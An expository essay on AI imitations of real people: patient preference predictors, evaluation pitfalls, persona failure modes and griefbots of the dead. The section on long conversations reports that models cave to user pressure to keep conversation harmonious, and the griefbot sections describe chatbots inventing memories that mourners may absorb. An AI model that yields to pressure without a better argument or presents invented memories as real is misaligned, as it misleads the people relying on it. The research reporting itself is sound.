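Doctors sometimes need to predict the judgment of a patient who can't speak and left no instructions. A common rule, *substituted judgment*, asks relatives to choose what the patient would have chosen. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and relatives or other chosen representatives answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. The representatives predicted the patients' answers correctly only 68 per cent of the time. They did no better when the patient had picked them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

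In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed predicting a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics. These characteristics would include age, education and religion, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Critics objected that such a prediction ignores the patient's own reasons. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* by proposing to fine-tune a language model on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and answers to questions about treatment. Their example is a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The model would estimate what she would choose, how she would want others to make the decision, and how certain she would be.

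The researchers had not tested their proposal. They pointed to a model fine-tuned on the publication records of three of them and to the Dennett model, but acknowledged that both imitated writing and argument, not medical wishes. In April 2026, when they answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, they were still working on a prototype.

The closest test so far used survey data. Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, trained conventional machine learning models on data from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people. The models predicted whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Accuracy reached 70.6 per cent, and every model, including one that used only demographic facts, predicted more accurately than the participants' partners.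 The result is encouraging for prediction in general, but the study didn't test whether a person's writing helps. The accuracy figure is also hard to judge without knowing how often a program that always predicted "yes" would have been right.

Two experiments with language models also did not use real patients' writing. In *Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations*, Nolan and colleagues described simulated patients' values to a model and had three experts score its treatment recommendations. The recommendations averaged 3.58 out of 5 for reflecting those values, though the model didn't have to infer them. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng gave GPT-4 examples of earlier choices between treatments. Accuracy rose from 53 per cent with five examples to 64 with ten and then levelled off, much as the formula for past ratings would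 suggest. But Gonzalez, Engelhard and colleagues note in *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* that earlier results of about 70 per cent came from data on people with similar preferences, which can't show whether a model tells patients apart.

Earp and colleagues also cite the 85 per cent that Park's interview twins reached, and suggest that a medical predictor with similar accuracy would be much better than most relatives. That figure is the twins' rate of agreement with people's answers divided by the rate at which people matched their own answers when asked again. The twins' actual rate of agreement was 69 per cent, almost the same as the relatives' 68. The twins and relatives were tested on different questions, so the similar rates don't show that a medical predictor would only equal relatives, but they remove the main reason to expect a large advantage.

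### Objections and replies

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor fails whatever the patient has written. If the archive contains a relevant statement, the family should read it with its date and context, because a fine-tuned model can't show whether the patient was joking or said it twenty years ago. If it contains nothing relevant, the model will still answer in something like the patient's voice, and the family may mistake a guess based on other people for evidence about their relative. Marchegiani proposes using AI instead to find the patient's own statements and show them word for word, sorted by whether they support or oppose the treatment.

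A patient's writing may bear only indirectly on a medical decision. They may have written nothing about feeding tubes but a great deal about independence, pain and a grandmother's last years. Marchegiani counts direct expressions of values as relevant, so a search could show the family these passages too. But someone still has to work out what the passages imply, and relatives have limited success at this. A model might combine many weak clues better than a tired family can, but nobody has compared them. On current evidence, the search tool seems safer because its users can see when it has found nothing.

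Earp and colleagues invent an email to illustrate how a model could give reasons. In it, John tells Jack that he would never want to be kept alive like Jack's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. The example also fits Marchegiani's argument, since the email would be just as useful without the model.

Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, two of the Swiss study's researchers, warned that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data instead of reflecting the patient's own. Earp and colleagues reply that builders can adjust how strongly fine-tuning changes a model, and that only testing will show how well this works. Results from the survey twins support the critics' concern, since the twins' answers were closer to a generic model's than to those of the people they were modeled on. Falling back on common views could also harm some groups more than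 others. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have orders against resuscitation, partly because of historical mistrust. A model that relied on such patterns would apply them to individuals who don't share them.

The prediction is hard to check, because the patient can't confirm it and a patient who recovers may have changed. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictors on healthy people's answers to hypothetical cases and, where possible, on people who are about to lose capacity. This is reasonable, but the answers are unstable. According to *Artificial intelligence and medical futility*, a review found that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably, which limits how accurate any predictor, human or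 machine, can be.

A harder question, raised by Ben Schwan, one of the critics, is whether the model should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the one that best fits the patient's values. For example, someone terrified of needles might refuse a drip that could save their life, even though they badly want to live. Earp and colleagues favor predicting the choice that fits the patient's values. That is probably the right ethical position, but it makes a predictor harder to test, because predictors are scored against the choices of healthy volunteers, which reflect their fears as well as their values.

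Some of these difficulties would shrink if people used the model while they could still correct it. One suggestion is for the model to draft an advance directive that the person edits and approves, so that the directive depends more on the person's approval than on the model's accuracy. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, tried something similar in workshops where 15 people trained an AI agent to represent them in planning their future care.

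### When the model has already read the answer

Judges, politicians and columnists are convenient subjects for testing how well a language model predicts a person's judgments, because they write a great deal and decide similar questions repeatedly, and their decisions are public. But the model has probably read about many of those decisions during training, so it may be recalling them when it predicts correctly.

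A model that remembers some of a person's past decisions can seem much better at predicting them than it is. Suppose it remembers 40 per cent of a judge's past rulings and predicts the rest correctly 60 per cent of the time. It would score 76 per cent on past cases (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60) but 60 per cent on future ones.

The best protection against a model already knowing a decision is to record its prediction before the person decides. Failing that, researchers can use decisions made after the model's training data ends, with web search turned off. They can also ask for a ruling using only the judge's name and the case, without any of the judge's writing. A model that succeeds has learned about the judge from elsewhere, perhaps from legal commentary, so its success doesn't show that it can learn a person's judgment from their writing and past choices. Removing names offers limited protection,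 because the facts of a well-known case identify it. Asking the model whether it remembers the ruling is also unreliable, because information learned in training can affect a prediction even if the model can't recite it.

This problem mostly doesn't arise for private people, because the training data contain little or nothing about them. So we could learn little about a twin of Nadia from a high score for a famous judge.

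Test material from public datasets may also have been in a model's training data. The models tested in TwinVoice did best on the part taken from eight novels in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. Those novels, including the lines the models had to identify, were very probably in their training data, which may explain the higher scores. Du and colleagues suggest instead that real social interaction is more demanding.

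Ye and colleagues took more care to guard against memorization. Their model might have seen the CANDOR calls, which were published in 2023. But the twins' conversations were new, and the prediction failed when the researchers swapped in another pair's conversation, so memory of the real calls can't easily explain the result. The swap is a weaker check on predictions from the real calls, because replacing a remembered transcript would also remove the memory.

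### How to measure what personal writing adds

A study could settle much of this by collecting three things from the same people: their private messages, their answers to a set of questions, and their answers to the same questions a few weeks later. The questions should be new, and should include some that each person has written about and some that the person hasn't. Researchers would then compare predictions from

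- demographic facts
- a few past decisions on similar questions
- the messages
- the past decisions and the messages together
- the past decisions and another person's messages

The difference between the last two is the most important result. If Nadia's messages improve the prediction and a stranger's don't, her writing contains information about her judgment that her past decisions don't. Testing a version of her messages reduced to plain facts would show whether her style matters as well as the content. The score should be the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers to each question, with the correlation between people's repeated answers as the ceiling.

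Some questions will get the same prediction under every condition, so they can't help compare the conditions. *From Weights to Words* (2026), which compares models fitted to people's choices, avoids this problem by testing participants on pairs of options where two models disagree. This makes the comparison more efficient, but the result applies only to such pairs, so researchers would also need a random set of questions.

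The main obstacle is small sample size. A study needs about 780 participants to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1 on a single question. Averaging over many questions reduces that number, but the studies of full private archives have included between one and twelve people.

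## How and why imitations go wrong

Imitations of different people, built by different methods, make many of the same mistakes. Some come from how developers train language models. Others happen because the available records of the person lack information the model needs, and it makes up something plausible instead.

### The assistant shows through

Post-training favours polite, balanced and helpful replies, and a model keeps many of these habits when told to speak as someone else. Nadia began her reply to a question about the high street with "honestly no", but an imitation of her might write, "Great question! There are good arguments on both sides, so it depends what matters most to you."

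Guo and colleagues got similar replies when they asked about big and small cities. The volunteer had simply chosen big ones, but three of the five imitations hedged. One reply praised the opportunities in big cities and then warned about the competition, and another leaned towards big cities but mentioned sometimes wanting the quiet of a small town.

The largest measurement of what post-training does comes from Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. In one experiment, people saw strings such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" and pressed one key for a real English word and another for a made-up one. The researchers checked how much probability each model gave to the key that the person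 actually pressed. If that probability is *p*, the score for the response is

−log *p*

and a lower average score means a better fit. Suppose someone presses the first key seven times in ten. A model that gives this key a probability of 0.7 scores 0.61 on average. A model that gives it 0.99 scores 1.39, although both models would guess the same key every time.

The researchers compared base models with their post-trained versions in three families of open models, Qwen, Llama and Olmo. The base model fitted people better in almost every comparison. The average gap, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. Both are below 0.2, which Cohen called a small effect. But across four generations of Qwen, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and 0.16, even though the base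 models kept improving.

Binz and colleagues found that post-trained models guess people's responses correctly less often than base models do, with the widest gap in experiments on language and on reasoning. So post-trained models don't fit worse only because they put too much probability on the most likely answer, as the second model in the example does. The researchers suggest that base models pick up people's reasoning shortcuts and biases from human text, and that training for correct answers then overwrites them.

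Psych-201 measures how well models fit people in general, so a base model's advantage doesn't mean it would imitate a specific person like Nadia better. When the researchers added facts about each participant, such as age, education and clinical diagnoses, the predictions hardly changed (*d* between −0.02 and 0.02). The study also leaves out the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, whose base versions aren't available for comparison.

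Further training on human behaviour reduces the problem. Centaur, a model trained on choices from psychology experiments, fitted people better on experiments it had never seen, by 0.28 standard deviations. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes fourteen more such models, built from base models because of the evidence against post-training. Fine-tuning on one person's messages probably works similarly, and it helped a small Llama model fool more acquaintances than Claude did. It doesn't remove the problem completely, since one of the three imitations that hedged about big cities came from a fine-tuned model.

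### The typical person in place of the individual

When a persona doesn't settle a question, a model tends to give the answer typical of people who fit the persona. Nadia's age, sex and politics might suggest that she welcomes the closure, so the imitation writes, "yes!! cleaner air and somewhere nice to sit". A reader who doesn't know about her mother would see nothing wrong with the reply.

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, measured how strong this tendency is. They took 14,000 participants in the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries, and used each person's survey data, including country and personal values, to write a persona. Two models then answered 15 attitude questions in the role of each participant. The researchers also used the participants' real answers to estimate the typical answer for each persona.

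| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the typical answer for the persona | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | 0.28 | 0.26 | not applicable |
| Variance that the persona accounts for, as a share of human variance | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Independent patterns in the answers to the 15 questions | 5.0 | 5.3 | 9.7 |

The models' answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer (0.59 for Gemini and 0.55 for GPT-5-mini) than real people's answers did (0.44), but they matched the individuals poorly. If a model's answer were related to the person's answer only through the typical answer, the correlation between the two would be about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26 for Gemini and 0.55 × 0.44 = 0.24 for GPT-5-mini. The actual correlations were only 0.02 higher, so the models captured almost nothing about a person beyond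 what people with the same persona have in common.

Generating the answers again doesn't recover what distinguishes the person being imitated. Repeated runs varied only 12 per cent as much as real people's answers vary around the typical one. Withholding the three facts that influenced the models most didn't help either, because the models then relied on a few of the others.

Newer models also give personas from the same demographic group answers that are too similar. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compares real people's answers to survey questions about environmental policy with those of personas played by GPT-6 Sol. Two real people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 4 to 8 per cent of the time, while two personas from the same group did so 46 to 47 per cent of the time.

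### Does more detail help?

Several studies in 2026 found that longer personas can make simulated people more alike. Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, began with personas that gave only an age and a gender, then added education, a decision-making style and a background. They recorded a model's internal activity while it answered questions about preferences as each persona. In a post-trained Qwen model with 72 billion weights, the average distance between the activity for different personas fell by 59 per cent, from 14.38 for the shortest descriptions to 5.90 for the richest. It fell by about 35 per cent in the base version, so post-training seems to add to this problem too.

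Because internal distances don't measure opinions, the researchers also looked at behaviour. They found pairs of demographic groups that disagree strongly in real surveys and checked whether the simulated groups disagreed too. The correlation between real and simulated disagreement ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 depending on the model and the task. Personas with only an age and a gender averaged 62 per cent accuracy in predicting whether companies' posts would attract a lot of engagement, compared with 51 to 53 per cent for detailed customer profiles.

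Yao (2026) found a less regular pattern in *More Is Not More*, where seven models answered 100 open-ended questions as 20 invented people. One sentence giving an occupation produced most of the gain in variety of opinion. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location reduced variety in three of the models, but a life story of about 150 words brought some of it back in all seven.

Other evidence suggests that detailed information about a person helps. Park and colleagues' twins predicted their targets much better from interviews and survey answers than from demographic facts, and their answers matched a generic model's less often. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) also found that interview transcripts generally improved predictions over demographic facts alone. Interviews that an AI program adapted to each participant improved predictions no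 more than interviews with fixed questions did.

Differences in the source of the detail explain much of the conflict. Bhattacharyya's and Yao's personas described invented people or types of customer, while Park's transcripts contained what real people had said. An invented biography can't improve the prediction of a real person's answers, because it isn't about a real person. The studies also measured different things. A fact about Nadia's mother can correct the prediction for Nadia without making a thousand simulated people any more varied.

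*The Average Patient* (2026) compares both kinds of detail by having models play psychiatric patients filling in questionnaires about their symptoms. Adding a biography made the simulated answers hardly any more realistic. Showing the model five real answer sheets from patients with similar scores helped most, but the answers still had only 31 to 57 per cent of the variety of real ones. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models on questionnaires about work and found that neither examples of real answers nor an instruction to avoid bias eliminated the differences between simulated and real answers.

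Real facts don't always help either. Binz and colleagues added people's real ages and education, but these reveal little about whether someone will take "bunkpunk" for a word. Suchecki and Florès's models gave real facts far too much weight. Detail seems to help when it is the person's own and relevant to the question, as Nadia's messages about the pharmacy are.

### Invented memories and knowledge the target lacks

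If a friend asks an imitation of Nadia about a holiday that the archive doesn't cover, the model can still write "omg the ferry!! mum was so seasick". The reply fits Nadia's family and her style, but the model has no record of whether there was a ferry. Pre-training teaches a model to continue text in a likely way, and a question about a holiday is likely to be followed by a story about it.

In *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, Renze (2026) checked such stories against records of her own life. In 2025 she used several OpenAI models to draft a book of 366 daily entries in her voice, each built around a memory. The models got a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. An AI auditor then compared each entry's main scene with her memoirs, articles and talks.

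| Result of the check | Entries |
|---|---|
| The records support the scene | 12 |
| Real people or places, but no support for the scene | 227 |
| No connection to the records | 108 |
| The records contradict the entry | 19 |

Many of the errors were close to the truth. Renze had lived on a sailboat, and some entries described her as an ocean sailor. She had nearly died in a car accident as a teenager, and some entries placed a crash in her adult life. Others included children she doesn't have.

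These figures don't mean that 97 per cent of the scenes were false, since no archive records everything that happens to someone. The study covers one person. AI models assigned nearly all the labels, although separate AI raters agreed with 95 to 98 per cent of the sampled verdicts on whether the records supported a scene. The models also had to produce a memory to suit each quotation, which encouraged invention.

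Newer models did no better under the same conditions. Renze had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 write entries for 60 of the days, and none of the 120 entries contained a scene that her records supported. She then gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her records and told it to use only supported material and to admit when it didn't know. This time the records supported 10 of the 60 scenes.

Another remedy is to let the software detect the gaps. *Synthius-Mem* (2026) describes a memory system that stores only facts the person has stated, so an empty search result signals that a question assumes something without evidence. This prevents false memories but makes the imitation less faithful. Nadia remembers her own wedding, so a program that replies "I have no record of that" is accurate but doesn't sound like her.

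An imitation can also go wrong by using true information that the target doesn't have. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studied this with fictional characters. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about a mirror hidden in a warehouse, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. When a companion asks what the mechanics said, the model, speaking as the character, mentions the mirror and the warehouse.

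A model could name the right object by luck, so Zhang wrote each scene in two versions with different hidden facts. To cancel out lucky guesses, Zhang took the share of replies that mentioned the fact from their own scene and subtracted the share that mentioned the fact from the other version. Across 11 open models, the difference was 67 percentage points for speech the character couldn't understand and 72 for speech it couldn't hear. Most of the models answered correctly when Zhang asked them separately what the character could perceive, so they had the information they needed to stay in character but didn't use it.

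Stronger models mostly avoided the mistake. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when the prompt merely listed the languages the character spoke, but 3 when allowed to reason for longer. Changing the prompt's layout, however, raised two strong models from almost nothing to 13 and 21 points. The reliable solution was to leave out of the prompt anything the character couldn't have observed.

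Someone building an imitation of Nadia could do the same. Her own messages contain little she doesn't know. But if her brother adds his to fill gaps in the archive, the imitation may mention a surprise party the family kept from her, unless the software removes everything she never saw.

Filtering the prompt can't remove what the model learned in training. Asked about the high street, an imitation of Nadia might correctly explain the legal procedure for closing a road, which she has never looked up. Peng and colleagues' survey twins showed this flaw by answering every factual question correctly. *CHARM* (2026) tests historical characters for the same weakness. It asks whether a character has heard of some modern thing, then separately asks a factual question about it, because a model may deny knowing about something and then describe it.

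### Losing the character in a long conversation

An imitation can start well and become less accurate as the conversation goes on. The imitation of Nadia says it opposes the closure. A friend replies that the cafés could put tables outside, and four messages later it writes, "ok you've convinced me, let's get those cars out". The real Nadia would have brought up the car park again.

*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reports that an earlier study found this change, known as *persona drift*, within eight rounds of conversation. One proposed cause is that the persona usually appears only once, at the start of the prompt, and carries less weight as other text accumulates. A 500-word persona makes up half the text after 500 words of chat, but only one eleventh after 5,000. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses another explanation, that a model's character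 settles into whatever behaviour its training reinforced most.

Researchers can measure drift by asking a simulated person the same questions at intervals. *SPASM* (2026) asks about worries, feelings and goals at set points in a conversation, turns each answer into an embedding, and calculates its cosine distance from the first answer. This shows whether the character changes but not whether it was accurate to begin with. Some change may also be realistic, since real people's feelings change during a conversation.

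The subject of a conversation affects how far a model drifts from its character. *The Assistant Axis* reports on 100 simulated conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of subject. Models stayed close to their usual Assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but moved far from it when users worked through emotional problems or discussed whether AI is self-aware. *ContextEcho* (2026) found drift in very long coding sessions across 23 models, though some changed far more than others, and condensing the earlier conversation didn't reliably undo it. Both studies measured changes in the Assistant, so they are only indirect evidence about imitations of real people.

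*DEBATE* (2025) gives more direct evidence on agreement. It compares discussions among groups of four people with simulations of the same kind of discussion, and measures disagreement as the standard deviation of the group's opinions. In a sample that human annotators scored, disagreement in public posts fell by 0.12 among people and by 0.24 among copies of Llama 3.1 8B. In private opinions, it fell by 0.11 among people and by 0.33 among the copies. Because real people also moved towards each other, an imitation that never changed its opinion would be wrong too.

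A standard mathematical model of group discussion shows what too much agreement does to one person. It has the form

new opinion = *s* × (average of current opinions) + (1 − *s*) × (starting opinion)

where *s*, the susceptibility, runs from 0 to 1. Suppose Nadia's support for the closure starts at 20 out of 100, and she talks to a friend who stays at 80. With *s* at 0.3, her support rises slowly and settles at about 31. With *s* at 0.8, it reaches 44 after one round and 54 after two, and settles at 60, so she has changed sides. *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) fitted a model of this kind to discussions of 20 rounds among groups of five AI agents, and estimated average susceptibilities above 0.8. The prompt had told the agents that they could take their starting beliefs into account.

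According to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), models often give way when a user presses them, even without a better argument, because developers have optimised them for harmonious conversation. Reminding a model of its starting position helps. *DEBATE* found that removing the agents' starting opinions from memory roughly doubled GPT-4o-mini's loss of disagreement, from 0.28 to 0.57 in posts and from 0.32 to 0.59 in private. A builder can therefore repeat Nadia's position in the prompt at every turn. This works only if the builder has her position right, since the model would defend a wrong one just as firmly.

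### One person with several voices

People also write differently to different readers. Suppose Nadia swears in 30 per cent of her messages to her brother and never swears to her employer, and that four fifths of her archive is messages to her brother and the rest is messages to her employer. A model that imitates the archive as a whole will swear in 24 per cent of its messages to either of them, which is too rarely for her brother and far too often for her employer. A good model will adjust if it can work out who is writing to it, but a short greeting gives it little evidence.

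The two dating apps supplied a little over 1 per cent of the messages in the archive that Wellyanto and colleagues used, so a model trained on the whole archive would mostly learn how the author writes to friends. Shi and colleagues trained only on conversations whose other participants had agreed. This was considerate, but it meant that their training data included no examples of how the targets wrote to anyone else.

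Builders can label each message with its date and the kind of relationship, then search or train on only the messages that fit the current reader. But this leaves less data to work from. Nadia may have sent 50,000 messages to friends and 200 to her doctor, so an imitation that speaks to a doctor must either use the voice from her other conversations or rely on those 200 messages.

People also change with age, which may be why the gains in the Individual Turing Test stopped after about eight years of messages. The test can't confirm this because each step added both more messages and older ones. A small model with few adjustable weights might have stopped improving after that many messages, whatever their age. Comparing four recent years of messages with an equal number of messages from four old years would separate the two explanations.

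Outdated opinions are harder to notice than outdated slang. Before her mother's hip got worse, Nadia might have written that the town centre would be lovely without cars. A search for messages about cars in the high street would find that message first, and the imitation would repeat, in her own words, an opinion she gave up years ago. Dates in the prompt help the model prefer newer evidence, but only if there is some.

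### What better models and methods can fix

Failures in which the model has the right information but doesn't use it are the most likely to be fixed. Zhang's strongest models kept hidden facts out of their characters' replies, and reminders and fine-tuning make models drift less and act less like an assistant. But progress won't be automatic, since the post-training gap in Psych-201 grew with each generation of Qwen. Developers would have to train models to imitate people, or at least stop training them in ways that make them worse at it.

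The tendency to answer as the typical person is only partly fixable. Ahn and colleagues' regression, which also used other participants' answers, made better predictions from the same records than the twins did, so better methods could probably recover some of what the twins miss. But a short persona accounted for only 19 per cent of the variance in people's answers in Suchecki and Florès's data, so even a perfect model that saw nothing else could not exceed a correlation of 0.44 with those answers.

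Some information is missing from the archive, such as a holiday that left no trace, the way Nadia speaks to someone whose messages weren't included, or a change of mind after the last message. No model can recover this information, and a better model can only recognise the gaps and stop filling them.

Researchers can tell the two kinds of failure apart by changing one thing at a time. If a stronger model does better with the same archive, the archive contained the information and the weaker model missed it. If several strong models fail in the same way, then succeed once a few more relevant messages are added, the archive lacked the information. For Nadia and the high street, those might be the messages about her mother's walk from the car park. Without them, an accurate model would put the chance that she supports the closure near 50%. A single reply in her voice has to be for or against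 the closure, so the software would need to show that probability next to it.

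## Chatbots of the dead and the risk of deception

The developer of a chatbot that imitates a living person can ask that person to fill gaps in their archive and, later, to check whether the imitation is accurate. Once the person has died, only the survivors can do either, and they are usually also the customers, as when a brother wants to talk to his dead sister again.

### What goes in and what the family gets

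If Nadia recorded her memories with a service such as HereAfter AI, he could ask about her life and hear her real voice reply. If she didn't, he could pay a start-up to turn her surviving photos, videos, social media posts and emails into a chatbot or a talking avatar. *‘Digital resurrection’ leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O’Grady, 2026) describes a panel in October at which Leah Plunkett, a legal scholar at Harvard, named two such start-ups, Seance AI and Re;memory.

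The best-known early griefbot needed only a short description of the dead person and some of her old messages. In 2020 Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian whose fiancée Jessica had died eight years earlier, typed these into Project December, and the software wrote replies as her. The game designer Jason Rohrer had built the website on GPT-3. Jason Fagone told the story in the *San Francisco Chronicle* in 2021. Project December has since charged $10 for a conversation.

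Many mourners don't use a specialist service. For *Remember You*, Li and Lan (2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had talked to simulations of the dead. Seventeen had described the dead person to Doubao, ByteDance's general-purpose chatbot, and asked it to play the part. Three had used Xingye, an app for chatting with invented characters.

These imitations are based on very little material compared with the research systems. The table includes the griefbots that Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) built for *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, a study at the University of Colorado Boulder.

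| Imitation | What the builder had about the person |
|---|---|
| Barbeau's simulation of Jessica | A short description and some old messages |
| Griefbots by Manning and colleagues | A mourner's brief description of the person |
| Park and colleagues' interview twins | A two-hour interview, about 6,500 words |
| Shi and colleagues' best imitations | About 13,000 of the person's own replies |
| Wellyanto and colleagues' impersonator | 434,085 messages and a 2,400-word autobiography |

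Shi and colleagues' best model had 13,000 replies to learn from and passed for the real person in only 44 per cent of three-minute chats. A griefbot built from a single paragraph of text should be far less likely to pass with a friend who is looking for faults.

The paragraph describing the dead person also comes from the survivor. If Nadia's brother writes that she was funny, stubborn and devoted to their mother, the model can put his view of her into new words, but it has no other source on her, so anything more specific is a guess.

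For *Synthetic afterlives*, the British researchers Kidd and Nieto McAvoy (2025) worked through several such services step by step. They also talked to digital versions of themselves, as Nieto McAvoy (2025) explains in *Can you really talk to the dead using AI?* This is an unusually good test because the person being imitated is alive and can say what the bot got wrong, so mourners can't check a bot this way.

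### Sixteen people talk to a simulated relative

Manning and colleagues compared a griefbot that speaks as the dead person ("I love tulips") with one that speaks about them ("Jenny's favorite flower was the tulip"). They recruited 16 people aged 22 to 50, ten of whom chose a grandparent. Each filled in a short survey about the dead person's character and way of talking, then chatted for about 20 minutes with each version, in random order.

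Behind the scenes, a researcher pasted each message into GPT-4, checked the answer and pasted it back. The participants had met the researcher and knew that the system was a simulation. Each reply took 60 to 90 seconds, so each participant could have received at most about 20 replies from each version.

Most participants found the first-person version closer and more believable. One said it gave them the closure they needed. Another remembered that her grandmother had once promised to visit her after death, and thanked the bot for keeping the promise.

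Whether a reply was convincing depended mostly on its wording. One man's bot had his stepfather's background right, but the man lost all sense of him when it used a greeting his stepfather would never have used. "It was like, okay, that's not him anymore," he said. A woman noticed that "mija" was the only one of the bot's Spanish endearments her grandmother would have used, but she let it pass. Another participant's grandmother used to talk at her instead of with her, so the long descriptive paragraphs of the third-person version happened to make it seem more like her grandmother.

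Manning and colleagues conclude that participants valued emotional fit over factual accuracy. That preference makes sense for a person who wants comfort, but emotional fit is a poor test of how accurate the imitation is. One participant was most impressed when the bot asked, "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered how it had come up with the line. But nearly any affectionate relative might say this to nearly anyone, so a model can write it without knowing anything about this particular family friend, just as it can guess the average answer to a survey question without knowing anything about the respondent.

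In the recognition tests described earlier, friends were trying to spot an imitation, but here the judges wanted the imitation to succeed and helped it do so. Several people addressed the third-person version as "grandpa" even though it had introduced itself as speaking about him. Nobody made the opposite mistake. Some participants also asked about things they had forgotten or never known about the person, so they couldn't tell whether the answers were right.

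These were single sessions with a human checking every reply, so the study can't tell us what happens over months.

### Twenty-six people who kept going

Li and Lan's participants had all used their simulations for at least a month, half of them for more than six months and two for two years. Interviews lasted 40 minutes to an hour. The dead included parents, grandparents, a boyfriend, a brother, a teacher and one celebrity.

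The participants edited their portrayals of the dead from the start. One woman, identified as S17, told the chatbot about her grandmother's warm memories, regrets and illnesses but left out anything shameful to the family. Others added catchphrases, a timeline of a romance or, where the platform allowed it, old voice recordings.

They then trained the bot by correcting it. S8 told hers, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." When the simulation of S9's uncle forgot things, S9 instead decided that forgetting was normal at his uncle's age. Both responses keep the illusion going and test it only against the survivor's own idea of the person. That idea can also change. S8 said she would "gradually forget" her father's sternness because she didn't want him to become like that.

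S17 later showed her simulated grandmother an old photograph. The chatbot replied that the day had been windy and that it had told S17 to wear her scarf, but she had wrapped it around her grandmother's neck instead. S17 couldn't remember this. "Does this memory actually exist and I just forgot," she wondered, or had the software invented it? A scarf on a windy day is the sort of detail a language model would invent, but the memory may be real. Nobody except her grandmother seems to have been there to confirm it.

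S17 noticed the problem. Li and Lan report that the boundary between generated and real memories blurred for their participants over time, though the scarf is the only example they describe in which someone couldn't tell which was which. They asked people about their memories but had no record of what those people remembered before they started using the chatbot. The study can therefore show that users worry about confusing generated memories with real ones, but how often they do so is unknown.

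### Ward's argument

Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls this confusion "mnemonic distortion" in *Conversational AIs and Mnemonic Distortion*, published on 3 November 2026. It happens when a system's misrepresentations of a dead person become part of someone's memory of that person. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) explains her six-step argument in detail.

1. A generative griefbot produces new claims about the dead person, whatever the user wants from it.
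2. Some of those claims are false.
3. True and false claims arrive in the same voice, style and chat window, so nothing marks which is which. Ward calls this boundary conflation.
4. Mourners are badly placed to sort them out. People overestimate how accurate language models are, they trust a source that answers back more than one that doesn't, and grief makes it harder to think.
5. Some false claims therefore enter the mourner's memory, and from then on part of the mourner's idea of the person comes from the machine.
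6. This is a harm, because the mourner wanted to remember the person.

Ward gives the example of a biography of a writer you know well. Most of it matches what you know, so you believe the rest, including passages the biographer made up. A griefbot can mislead in the same way. If it says "honestly" in the right places, Nadia's brother will tend to trust what follows.

Ward also answers people who say they only want to feel close to the dead person, not to get information. Someone who asks a simulated father's opinion of the headlines will still end up believing something about his views.

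One objection is that memory of the dead was never reliable. In *How Well Can We Remember Someone's Life after They Die?*, published in Scientific American, a memory scientist who distrusts her own memories sees no reason to put more trust in those of a dead loved one. People tend to photograph holidays and smiles, present themselves well in letters, and embellish family stories as they retell them. Ward accepts that memory is reconstructive and that a sibling's account can change how we remember a parent. So the argument has to show that a griefbot's effect on memory is different in kind, or at least much worse.

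Photographs and letters differ fairly clearly from a chatbot of the dead, because they can mislead by what they leave out but don't produce new statements. voxdw's newsletter essay *I am not in here* compares a shoebox of letters, where every sentence is the dead person's, with a bot whose invented sentences accumulate under that person's name. Suppose Nadia's brother gives a chatbot 300 of her messages, and it sends him 30 a night. On the tenth night he has read as many invented messages as real ones. After six months he has read about 5,400 invented messages, or eighteen for each real one.

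Relatives are harder to distinguish from griefbots, because they do make new claims about the dead, some of them false. But an aunt speaks as herself, and she may have seen what she describes. Her niece knows that this is the aunt's version, knows that the aunt exaggerates, and can ask who else was there. A griefbot speaks in the voice of the person it describes, so its version seems to have the best possible authority.

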